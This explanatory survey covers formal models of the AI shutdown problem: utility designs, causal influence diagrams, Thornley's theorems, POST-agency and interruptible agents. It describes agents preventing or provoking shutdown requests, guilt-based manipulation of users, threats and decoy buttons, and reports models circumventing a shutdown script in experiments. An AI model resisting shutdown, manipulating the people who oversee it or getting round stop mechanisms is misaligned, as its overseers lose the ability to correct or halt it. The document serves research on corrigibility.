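# Formal models of the shutdown problem: human shutdown requests in Markov and causal models

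## What is a shutdown problem, and what does it take to write one down?

A shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that pursues a goal, stops when a human asks it to, and does not try to influence whether the human asks. Researchers in AI safety study it as a small case of corrigibility, the property of cooperating with people who try to correct a system or switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) formalized the problem using a shutdown button. They chose shutdown because it is a crude form of correction and therefore manageable to model, though they did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents.

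Programmers can easily make simple software stop at the press of a button. Soares and colleagues explain that shutdown becomes difficult once a system is capable enough to disable the shutdown code, block the button, talk the programmers out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button. What the system does depends on its goals and on what it expects each option to lead to, so a formal model has to specify both.

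### A chatbot and a user who may want to leave

The running example comes from *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023). A developer trains a highly competent chatbot to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some people value these conversations and others would be better off without them, but the chatbot cannot directly observe which kind of person a given user is. At some point the user may want to stop, and the chatbot has two ways to keep the conversation going. Early on, it can shape the conversation so that the user never asks to end it. If the user asks anyway, it can open a new chat window and continue there.

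Something like the first of these already happens in commercial products. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps, with the language model GPT-4o playing the user. In 37% of cases, the app used one of six tactics to keep the user from leaving, such as appealing to guilt or hinting that it had something still to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment, so extra time in the app is poor evidence that the user wanted it. A goodbye is still weaker than a shutdown request, since the user can close the app whatever it replies.

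### The informal demands

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's list of what people want from a shutdownable agent. The agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. The problem would be trivial without the last requirement, because a chatbot that never starts a conversation meets the other two.

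The 2015 definition of corrigibility is broader. A corrigible agent "must at least tolerate and preferably assist the programmers" when they try to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they are broken. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Under this last requirement, the chatbot could not hand the conversation to a second bot that ignores the word "stop".

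Thorstad changes Thornley's list in ways that matter for modelling. He refers to a shutdown request rather than a button press, so the list also covers a user who types a sentence. He also drops the ban on causing requests. Soares and colleagues wanted that ban because an agent that gains from being shut down might do harm on purpose to frighten its programmers into pressing the button. Thorstad is thinking of an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe, and which would do nothing wrong by encouraging people to stop it. A plain ban on causing requests would rule out honest warnings along with staged threats, and an arrow from the agent's behaviour to the request in a causal diagram could represent either.

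H is the user's request, with H=0 when the user asks the chatbot to stop and H=1 when the user lets it continue. S is what actually happens, with S=0 when the chatbot has stopped.

### Utility, policies and Markov decision processes

To predict the chatbot's behaviour, a modeller needs a score for each outcome, called its utility, and a way of handling uncertainty. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. If utility is measured in minutes, an even chance of ten more minutes or none has an expected utility of five. A policy specifies the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it may face. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility of any available policy.

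When an agent acts repeatedly, the standard model is a Markov decision process. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, define it through these ingredients:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s' | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s' after action a in state s;
- a reward R(s, a) at each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t.

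The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

A bare version of the chatbot needs only two states, talking and stopped. Each minute of talking earns a reward of 1, "stopped" earns 0 forever, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the chatbot is polite, the user stays for another minute with probability 0.5, and the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. If it uses guilt, the user stays with probability 0.9, and the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, so the optimal policy is to use guilt.

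However, this model contains no shutdown request. It combines the user's wish to leave with dropped connections and flat batteries in one transition probability, so nobody could use it to check whether the chatbot obeyed. Modellers can add shutdown in various ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) represents it as an action, OFF, that takes the agent to a state where its reward is zero forever. This encoding fits an agent that switches itself off, but a different one is needed when a human switches the agent off.

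### Observing a request and setting one

A causal graph represents the shutdown request as a separate variable from its causes and effects. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Each node also has a mechanism, which is a function or table of probabilities that specifies how its value depends on the nodes with arrows into it.

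Consider a machine that develops a fault with probability 0.1, and an operator who presses the stop button exactly when there is a fault. The graph is fault → press. Suppose a colleague in another room learns that the operator has pressed. Then

P(fault | press) = P(fault and press) / P(press) = 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.

This is conditioning: the colleague sets aside every case without a press and looks at what remains.

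Now suppose a technician presses the button to test it, at a time unrelated to the state of the machine. The press is no longer evidence of a fault, and P(fault | do(press)) = 0.1. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention. To calculate its effect, one deletes the arrows into the variable, replaces its mechanism with a constant, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls this "breaking" the arrows. The effects further down the graph remain, so a working button stops the machine whoever presses it.

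The difference carries over to the value of letting the machine run. Let running be worth 1 when the machine is sound and −10 when it is faulty, with stopping worth 0. If the operator has looked and not pressed, the machine is certainly sound:

E[U | no press] = 1.

If someone has jammed the button so that no press can occur, the silence carries no information:

E[U | do(no press)] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1.

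An agent that jams its own button has brought about the second situation, and valuing that situation at 1 would be a mistake.

Probabilities alone do not determine which calculation is right. The table for this example (fault and press 0.1, neither 0.9) would be the same if pressing the button caused the fault, but P(fault | do(press)) would then be 1. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues make the general point in *Causality* that working out what an intervention does requires the graph as well as the joint distribution.

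The same holds in noisier cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a potassium deficiency makes a woman called Cheryl likely both to eat bananas and to get migraines, though neither causes the other. The chance of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana, but if she intervenes and eats one, it is 0.26, the ordinary rate. Under causal decision theory, she should treat her own choice as an intervention, and so enjoy the banana. It also makes sense to treat an agent's choice of how to talk to its user as an intervention.

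### Reading incentives off a graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to predict what agents will do. These are causal graphs in which some nodes are decisions and some are utilities. The agent's policy supplies the mechanism at a decision node. Utility nodes hold the score that the agent maximises, and no arrows leave them. The remaining nodes are chance nodes, whose mechanisms are part of the environment. An arrow into a decision node comes from a variable that the agent observes before it decides.

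The chatbot's early decision D1 is how it conducts the conversation. Its late decision D2 is how it responds once the user has asked it to stop, or has not. Written out, the path is

D1 → H → D2 → S → U.

How the chatbot converses affects whether the user asks it to stop. The request informs the chatbot's response, which helps determine whether it stops, and stopping affects the utility. Carey and Everitt build their formal definition of a shutdown problem around this path: early decision → request → shutdown → utility.

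An agent has a control incentive on a variable when influencing that variable is a means to more utility. To define this precisely, Everitt and colleagues consider what would happen under an optimal policy if one variable X took the value it would have had under some other decision, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If this would change expected utility for every optimal policy, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. They prove that a graph with a single decision permits such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

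The chatbot makes two decisions, so a modeller must fix a rule for the late one before applying the theorem to the early one. Suppose an uninterrupted conversation would last ten more minutes, and the user has a 50% chance of asking to stop if the chatbot is polite but a 10% chance if it uses guilt. If the chatbot obeys every request, politeness is worth an expected 5 minutes and guilt 9, and the difference comes entirely from how each manner affects the request. If the chatbot ignores requests, the path breaks after H, both manners are worth 10 minutes, and the chatbot gains nothing by influencing what the user asks for. A designer who secures only obedience may therefore create a motive for manipulation, because obedience gives the chatbot a reason to control the request.

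A control incentive requires such a path, whatever the numbers. The path guarantees only that some assignment of numbers produces the incentive, and the actual numbers may not. An agent can also influence a variable as a side effect, without any incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the criterion with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. It can earn more by changing users' opinions, since a more emotional user may click more predictably. If the designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, the path through opinions disappears, though the posts may still change opinions.

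Removing a path differs from penalising what happens along it. Soares and colleagues object that penalties for manipulation leave the agent's motive in place, so it still has reason to look for ways of affecting its programmers' beliefs that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

Response incentives concern the opposite direction, from a variable to a decision. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) introduces them as changes in the world that a decision-maker can respond to and has an interest in responding to. A policy responds to X if setting X to a different value would change the decision in at least one set of circumstances. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. To test a graph for response incentives, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that carry no further information about utility,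 given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The graph permits a response incentive on X exactly when a directed path from X to the decision remains.

Whether the chatbot's late decision can have a response incentive depends on what the utility node represents. If utility is minutes, and minutes depend only on whether the chatbot stops, then the request adds no information about utility once the chatbot's response is fixed. The arrow from H to D2 is therefore removed, and an optimal chatbot can ignore the request. If the utility is the user's own, the user's hidden preferences L influence both the request and the utility, so the request is informative and a response incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues note that such an incentive may be desirable for a shutdown button, whereas a response incentive on race would be concerning in a system that predicts students' grades.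 A response incentive also doesn't guarantee obedience, since a chatbot that did the reverse of every request would still be responding to each one.

### What the modeller has to choose

The modeler has to decide how the shutdown request comes about. Soares and colleagues give the agent a probability that the button will be pressed after each of its possible first actions. Carey and Everitt make the request a chance node, so the human may follow any rule, including that of a user worn down by guilt. In an off-switch game, the human is instead a second player, and if the human is rational, the request is reliable evidence of what they want.

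A formal model must also specify what the agent observes. A direct arrow from H to D2 assumes that the request arrives and that the agent can recognise it, which real tests do not guarantee. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues set thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. Three of the models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models how to shut themselves down, by asking for the next problem as before, and the resistance disappeared. Some of the apparent disobedience may therefore have come from an unclear request, a possibility that a formal model excludes if it starts by taking H=0 as given.

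The model must also specify whose utility the utility node represents. Soares and colleagues use the programmers' first attempt to write down their goals, which they treat as possibly flawed. Carey and Everitt use the human's own utility and call a policy beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero. For the chatbot, the first could be minutes of conversation and the second the user's good, and the companion apps show how much the two can differ.

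Finally, models differ in whether the agent's influence on the request counts towards its score. In ordinary expected utility, it does. Farquhar et al., in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train agents only on the effects of their actions that do not pass through "delicate" parts of the state, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. If we treat the request as delicate and fix the chance that the user asks to stop at 50%, whatever the chatbot's manner, then being polite and making the user feel guilty each score 5 minutes. The chatbot no longer gains by making the user feel guilty, but the score does not penalize it for doing so.

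## Why does an ordinary goal give an agent a reason to influence the button?

An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility takes into account how its behaviour affects the chance of a shutdown request. For most goals, running for longer means achieving more, so the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Thornley 2024, *The shutdown problem*). Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how strong this incentive is. They have also found an opposite incentive, to get shut down.

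### Three steps and a button

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. It then observes o and learns from it whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button. Finally, it takes a second action, a2, and some of the available second actions count as shutting down. For each first action, the agent has a probability p(o ; a1) of making each observation. The agent chooses a1 rather than observing it, so in the notation of interventions this probability is P(o | do(a1)).

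In the model, a button press is the human's request, the signal that carries it, and the agent's observation of it, so every request reaches the agent. The model does not include the programmers' reasons for pressing the button.

The agent plans backwards. For each combination of first action and observation, it works out which second action it would take, and then it picks the first action with the best prospects:

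A2(a1, o) = the a2 that maximises U(a1, o, a2)

A1 = the a1 that maximises Σ p(o ; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)), summing over observations o.

The designer must choose U, the agent's utility function. The programmers have a normal utility U_N, which is their possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals, and a shutdown utility U_S. In the simplest version, U_S equals c_high if the agent's second action is a shutdown and a smaller value c_low otherwise. The obvious way to combine them is to set U equal to U_N if the button is not pressed and to U_S if it is.

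Soares and colleagues ask five things of U:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects, the agent maximises U_N.

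They knew of no U that met all five requirements. The obvious combination makes the agent obey, because after a press, shutting down gives a utility of c_high and everything else gives less. However, depending on the size of c_high, it can also give the agent a reason to prevent or cause the press.

### How much should shutdown be worth?

Taken alone, U_S expresses the same preferences whatever the two amounts are, as long as c_high is the larger. The size starts to matter once U_S and U_N are parts of one utility function, because the agent then compares what it gets for shutting down with what it gets for carrying on. Write c for c_high, and suppose the agent has three first actions:

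| First action | Utility if no press | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Prevent | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Cause | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

Either kind of manipulation reduces the agent's payoff from its task by 1, perhaps because it takes time. Preventing the press is better than the default when 8.1 + 0.1c > 5 + 0.5c, or c < 7.75. Causing the press is better than the default when 0.9 + 0.9c > 5 + 0.5c, or c > 10.25. If shutdown is worth nothing to the agent (c = 0), as for a chatbot whose payoff depends only on minutes of conversation, the default yields 5 and prevention yields 8.1.

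The general proof uses the same comparison. Let v be the utility of the preventing action if no press follows, χ its cost compared with the default, q the chance of no press under the default, and δ the amount by which the action lowers the chance of a press. Switching from the default to prevention changes expected utility by

δ(v − c) − qχ.

With probability δ, the agent now receives v where it would have received c. With probability q, the button would not have been pressed anyway, and the agent loses χ without benefit. The change is positive when c < v − qχ/δ, which here is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. This is Theorem 1, which states that for any action that lowers utility under U_N and makes a press less likely, there is a value of c_high below which the agent takes it. By Theorem 2, an agent will accept a loss of χ to make a press more likely if c > v + qχ/δ, which is 10.25 in the example.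 Above that value, an agent that could not reach its own button would have a motive to stage threats.

In this simple setting, Soares and colleagues set c_high to the most utility available without a press, which is 10. Leaving the button alone then yields 10, preventing a press 9.1 and causing one 9.9, so the agent doesn't interfere. Any value between 7.75 and 10.25 would have had the same effect, but only because manipulation lowers utility by 1. If each kind of manipulation lowered it by only 0.1, the value would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025, and if manipulation lowered it by nothing, only 10 would work. Soares and colleagues mention this narrowing in a footnote, but it matters a good deal. A more capable agent can presumably manipulate people with less loss of utility, so designers have less room for error with more capable agents, which are the ones that worry them most.

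Even a payment of exactly 10 has weaknesses. A first action that makes a press certain also earns 10, even if it would be disastrous under U_N without a press. The agent never reaches the case without a press, so it has no reason to prefer the default. A fixed payment can also become wrong when the agent's circumstances change. If the agent wins a lottery that raises the value of the default to 20 and manipulation to 19, it has a reason to prevent a press whenever c is below 17.75, so 10 is far too little. If the values fall to 5 and 4, any c above 5.25 gives the agent a reason to cause a press, and 10 is far too much. Soares and colleagues therefore go on to utility indifference, which recalculates the payment for each first action.

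An action can satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1 without being manipulative. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent spends extra effort making a new subagent corrigible, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press the button. Deceiving the programmers would also take effort and make a press less likely, so a modeller could tell the two actions apart only by adding variables for what the programmers believe and want.

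### Preferences in place of utilities

Thornley proves similar results without assuming that the agent has a utility function, so the problem does not depend on how two utility functions are combined. His agent has preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions). An agent that lacks a preference between two lotteries may be indifferent or may have a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one lottery makes it prefer that one. If it has a preferential gap, some improvements still leave it without a preference. For example, a graduate who cannot decide between a career in medicine and one in the theatre will probably still be undecided if the hospital raises its salary by a pound.

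Thornley places the agent in what he calls a shutdown-influencing state, where it has three actions. Leave does not interfere with the button, Prevent makes a press less likely, and Cause makes one more likely. (Thorstad calls this last action Press.) The probabilities of a press can again be 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, respectively. The agent shuts down immediately after a press, so it cannot disobey. The actions affect nothing but the chance of a press.

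By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what follows if the button stays unpressed will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers what follows a press will reliably choose Cause. The theorem rests on six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence.** The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is on offer.
- **Transitivity.** If it weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
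- **Backward Induction.** It predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
- **Better Chances.** It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to manipulate the button, it is indifferent between them.
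- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If it is indifferent between X and Y, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.

The button being pressed after Leave differs from its being pressed after Prevent only in what the agent tried to do, and by the two indifference conditions the agent does not care about that. The same goes for the unpressed outcomes. By transitivity, we can then treat all the pressed outcomes as one lottery and all the unpressed outcomes as another. By Backward Induction, the agent sees Prevent as a 0.9 chance of the unpressed lottery, Leave as a 0.5 chance and Cause as a 0.1 chance. By Better Chances, it therefore ranks Prevent first if it prefers the unpressed lottery and Cause first if it prefers the pressed lottery.

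When manipulation no longer carried a penalty, the safe interval for the payment c shrank to the single point at which the agent valued the pressed and unpressed cases equally. The same is true in Thornley's setting, where any strict preference about whether the button is pressed is enough to produce manipulation.

The Second Theorem is a reason to doubt that a useful agent could have such a preference only rarely, which might be enough to make it safe. The theorem adds the condition of Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, so an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent between them. If its preferences are also transitive, it must prefer Z to Y whenever it prefers Z to X. Thornley illustrates this with an agent built to discover facts, which may have a short or a long trajectory and discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should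 prefer more facts to fewer when comparing trajectories of the same length. It can then be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. There are 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them and must have one in at least 30.

### Costs, patience and aversion

Manipulating the button takes time and computing power in practice, and the Third Theorem concerns agents that would have to give something up to do it. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of the utility gained at each step, and assumes that the agent is indifferent between trajectories with the same utilities and the same time of shutdown. Let utility be the number of facts discovered. A reasonably patient fact-finder prefers finding nothing now and 101 facts at the next step, written (0, 101, shutdown), to finding 50 now and nothing at the next step,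 written (50, 0, shutdown). Suppose it is also indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and shutting down straight after finding the 50 facts, written (50, shutdown). By Transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown), so it would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down right after it.

The general argument begins with two trajectories, T and S, which are identical until a button press cuts S short. By Completeness, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.

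- If it likes T at least as much as S, patience supplies a trajectory that it prefers to T, with e less utility early on and more later. It therefore prefers this trajectory to S as well, and would give up e to avoid the press.
- If it likes S at least as much as T, patience supplies a trajectory that it likes less than T, with e more utility early on and less later. It therefore prefers S to this trajectory, and would forgo e to have the press happen.

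The more patient the agent, the larger e can be. Since patience also helps make an agent useful, Thornley concludes that usefulness and shutdownability trade off. He considers training impatient agents, but then people would have to ensure that manipulation required a larger sacrifice than the agent was still willing to make. The theorem describes only preferences between trajectories. To act on them, the fact-finder must also have some way to turn 50 facts' worth of effort into a delay.

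Another idea is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button. It would then violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, and the First Theorem would no longer apply. Thornley worries that if trainers punish the agent for physically blocking the button, it may learn to avoid only the methods they tested, and go on to build a decoy button or make threats. The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose shutdown is worth 0, running is worth 10, and the agent counts trying to prevent a press as a loss of 5. If it has a 0.9 chance of staying on when it tries to prevent a press and a 0.5 chance when it leaves the button alone, the expected values are 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4 and 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it leaves the button alone. If a rare opportunity raises the value of running to 100, the expected values become 85 and 50, so it tries to prevent the press.

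In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the Completeness condition. He proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means they have many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four when comparing two short trajectories or two long ones, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 mixed pairs. These are preferential gaps, so adding facts to one trajectory in a pair would not create a preference. From POST and some further conditions, Thornley derives Neutrality, the property that an agent never gives up something it values merely to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. A neutral agent therefore does not resist shutdown when resisting would require such a sacrifice.

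### Do the theorems show that a dangerous agent would resist?

Thorstad accepts the theorems and asks what they establish. When people hear that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, they often answer that someone could switch it off. The usual response is that switching it off would be hard, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty. More precisely, the claim is that it is difficult to design an agent that pursues its goals competently but, when its actions would lead to existential catastrophe, shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request.

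He doubts that the informal argument supports this conclusion. Self-preservation may help an agent achieve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. A catastrophe would also frustrate many goals, such as selling coffee, which requires living customers.

The restriction to particular circumstances is fair as a point about evidence. The First Theorem covers every shutdown-influencing state in which the agent has the relevant preference, whether the stakes are a maths problem or human survival, but it doesn't show how often agents have that preference when a catastrophe is near. However, designers can rehearse shutdown in harmless cases but not in an existential catastrophe, so they would have to infer how an agent would behave in a catastrophe from how it behaves in the harmless cases. An agent that obeyed only when it judged the danger to be real would meet Thorstad's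 demand only if its judgement were good, and a stop request is useful partly because it protects against bad judgement.

Thorstad's more important change is to add a request. He describes asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat the thing, but once asked, it would rather drop it. In Thornley's states, nobody has asked the agent for anything. Thorstad therefore separates the request from the button signal by adding an earlier step, at which a human may request shutdown before the agent decides whether to interfere with the button.

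The request may change what the agent believes. Suppose that shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth 10, unless it leads to a catastrophe, which the agent scores at −1,000 and considers to have a probability of 0.001. Before any request, continuing is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9. Suppose also that humans ask for shutdown with probability 0.9 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.05 if it isn't. After a request,

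P(catastrophe | request) = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995) ≈ 0.018,

and continuing is worth about −7.9. The First Theorem still holds, but the agent now prefers the pressed outcome, so it will help to bring about the press.

If the agent only wants paperclips and can go on making them after the catastrophe, it draws the same conclusion about the probability but still values continuing at 10, so it chooses Prevent. The argument from belief works only for an agent that gives human catastrophe some weight in its own utility. The same is true of Thorstad's other argument, that an agent which cares about human preferences would not be indifferent between defying and honouring a request, and so would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

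Thorstad knows this, and says that anyone who uses the theorems to predict catastrophe must defend the assumption that agents will be largely unconcerned with what people want. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that a dog can be disobedient without being a danger to its owner, and that trainers need to instil a special aversion to button manipulation only if the agent is otherwise disposed to defy people who beg it to stop. This reply seems logically right, since the proofs do not establish how much a future agent will care about people. But a little concern may not be enough, for the same reason that an aversion worth 5 was not enough when running was worth 100.

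Experimental results so far are mixed. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three models mostly got round a shutdown script. An instruction to comply reduced the avoidance rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad reports that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 2% of the time when told to put shutdown above every other instruction. A clear request changes what most of these models do, as Thorstad's account predicts. None of the tasks involved serious harm.

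Thorstad's enriched state also omits any choice the agent could make before the human decides whether to make the request. It therefore cannot represent the chatbot that shapes a conversation so that the user never asks to leave. Thorstad's definition of the problem forbids agents to prevent requests, but an agent in his model has no opportunity to do so. An agent that shares the human's fear of catastrophe would probably welcome the request as information, but the paperclip maker would have a reason to prevent it.

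A similar gap appears when Thorstad drops the ban on causing requests so that agents can warn of catastrophe. If shutdown is worth 11 to the agent in the three-step model, the default earns 10.5 and causing a press earns 10.8, so the agent spends effort on getting shut down when nothing is wrong. It obeys requests and does not prevent them, so it could violate only the vague demand that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. A better rule would forbid the agent to cause requests by deception or harm, but to state that rule, a modeller must represent how the agent causes the request.

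Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about agents outside their training data. An agent in a Markov decision process arrives in a new state, from which it can shut down or move on to other states it never met in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the reward functions that would have produced the best behaviour in training. If shutting down is best under one of these functions, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training just as well, because training involved neither state. Under the new function, shutting down is no longer best if the agent discounts the future only slightly. With nine such states, shutting down is best under at most about one in ten of the reward functions.

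The weak point is the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Thorstad points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, since it has learned something about theft. By the same reasoning, a model may learn something general about honouring shutdown requests. It would need some relevant experience to do so, and Thorstad agrees that training should include plenty of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks.

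### What does neutrality cost?

His last objection is to POST itself, which he thinks sacrifices a lot to solve a problem that nobody has shown to exist. Thornley's example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips illustrates what is lost. The agent makes some paperclips now and, if it survives the first step, makes two more.

| Action | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
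|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each length of life. Allowing it yields one more paperclip whether the agent shuts down early or late, so the neutral agent allows shutdown.

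Thorstad likens this to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not the authorities jail you, you will wish you had kept your money, so you should not pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already discussed a similar case, taken from the decision theorist James Joyce. A shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you will wish you had not paid. But you should pay, because you would rather lose $10 than have a smashed windscreen. A POST-agent, by contrast, does not prefer a longer life with two paperclips to a shorter life with one, so it has lost nothing according to its own preferences.

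That answer implies that the agent isn't irrational, but the people who use it may well prefer the longer run. Thorstad considers a small grid in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone its shutdown. A standard agent presses the button and collects every coin, while a POST-agent presses it half the time, however many more coins it could collect by doing so. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues, who trained such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), grant that the expected number of coins would better match the ordinary idea of usefulness. They instead measure an agent against the most coins it could have collected in the time it chose, because an agent that did well on total coins would have to prefer longer trajectories, and so would be liable to resist shutdown.

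Outside such grids the loss could be greater. Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, whatever it does. It will therefore face gambles like the one between Allow and Resist, where a neutral agent never gives anything up to run longer, not even in half of its choices. People can still extend its run themselves. The agent can also plan ahead. Suppose one option adds $1 to the user's account now, and another adds nothing now but $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. Thornley extends Neutrality to a rule that adds up the agent's utility for each possible length, ignoring how likely each length is. If a dollar counts the same at either length, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would invest even if it were 99% likely to shut down before the investment paid off, although the expected gain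 from investing would then be only three cents. Designers can give long trajectories less weight in training, but the agent will not adjust those weights when the odds change.

Neutrality also doesn't always rule out resisting shutdown. A neutral agent conditions on how long it runs, and a long run can be evidence of its own power. In one of Thornley's examples, the paperclip maker takes surviving an attempt to resist as a sign that it is powerful, and expects ten paperclips in that case instead of two. Resisting is then worse if it shuts down early but better if it shuts down late, so Neutrality no longer determines whether it resists. If the length of the run were set from outside, surviving would not be evidence of power. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one. The agent would therefore put very little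 effort into resisting, and in his example it raises its chance of survival by only 0.0001.

Cullen and colleagues tested whether language models could learn this kind of neutrality. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions with fixed trajectory lengths, giving less reward to a model that kept choosing the same length. They then offered the models gambles. In one, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor and has a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a 40% chance of a late one. The speech would score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The model can put effort into shifting the chances to 30% and 70%, but the speech then scores 3 or 8. Shifting the chances raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score for either shutdown time, so an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never do it. Before training, shifting the chances was the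 most likely answer on 59% of such questions for Qwen and 53% for Llama. After training, those figures fell to 1% and 0%. However, the average probability of choosing to shift the chances only roughly halved. Qwen's dropped to 0.30 from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23 from 0.42.

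## How can a Markov decision process represent a human who overrides the agent?

In the models so far, the agent decides how to respond to a press. With many real safety mechanisms it has no such choice, as when a safety driver grabs the steering wheel or an operator cuts the power to a robot arm. A Markov decision process can represent these overrides in two ways. The modeller can include the override in the transition probabilities, as one possible outcome of the agent's action in a certain state, or leave those probabilities unchanged and treat the override as someone else replacing the agent's action. A learning agent may behave very differently depending on which encoding it learns from, even though the physical event is the same.

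*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a warehouse robot to show the difference between modeling a shutdown as part of the environment and modeling it as a replacement of the robot's action. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If the shutdown is part of the environment, an attempt to carry a box is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. If the shutdown replaces the robot's action, a suitable learning algorithm still assigns carrying a box a value of 1, and the robot keeps going out. Staying indoors does little harm, but the first calculation would also give the robot a reason to disable its shutdown button.

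### Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme

The scheme has three components:

- The **interruption function** I(h) takes the history h of the agent's actions and observations and returns a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when an operator has sent a stop signal, or when the robot is at the edge of a cliff.
- The **interruption policy** π^INT chooses the actions during an interruption, such as standing still or backing away from the cliff.
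- The **sequence** θ_1, θ_2, … limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at each step.

If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a at step t is

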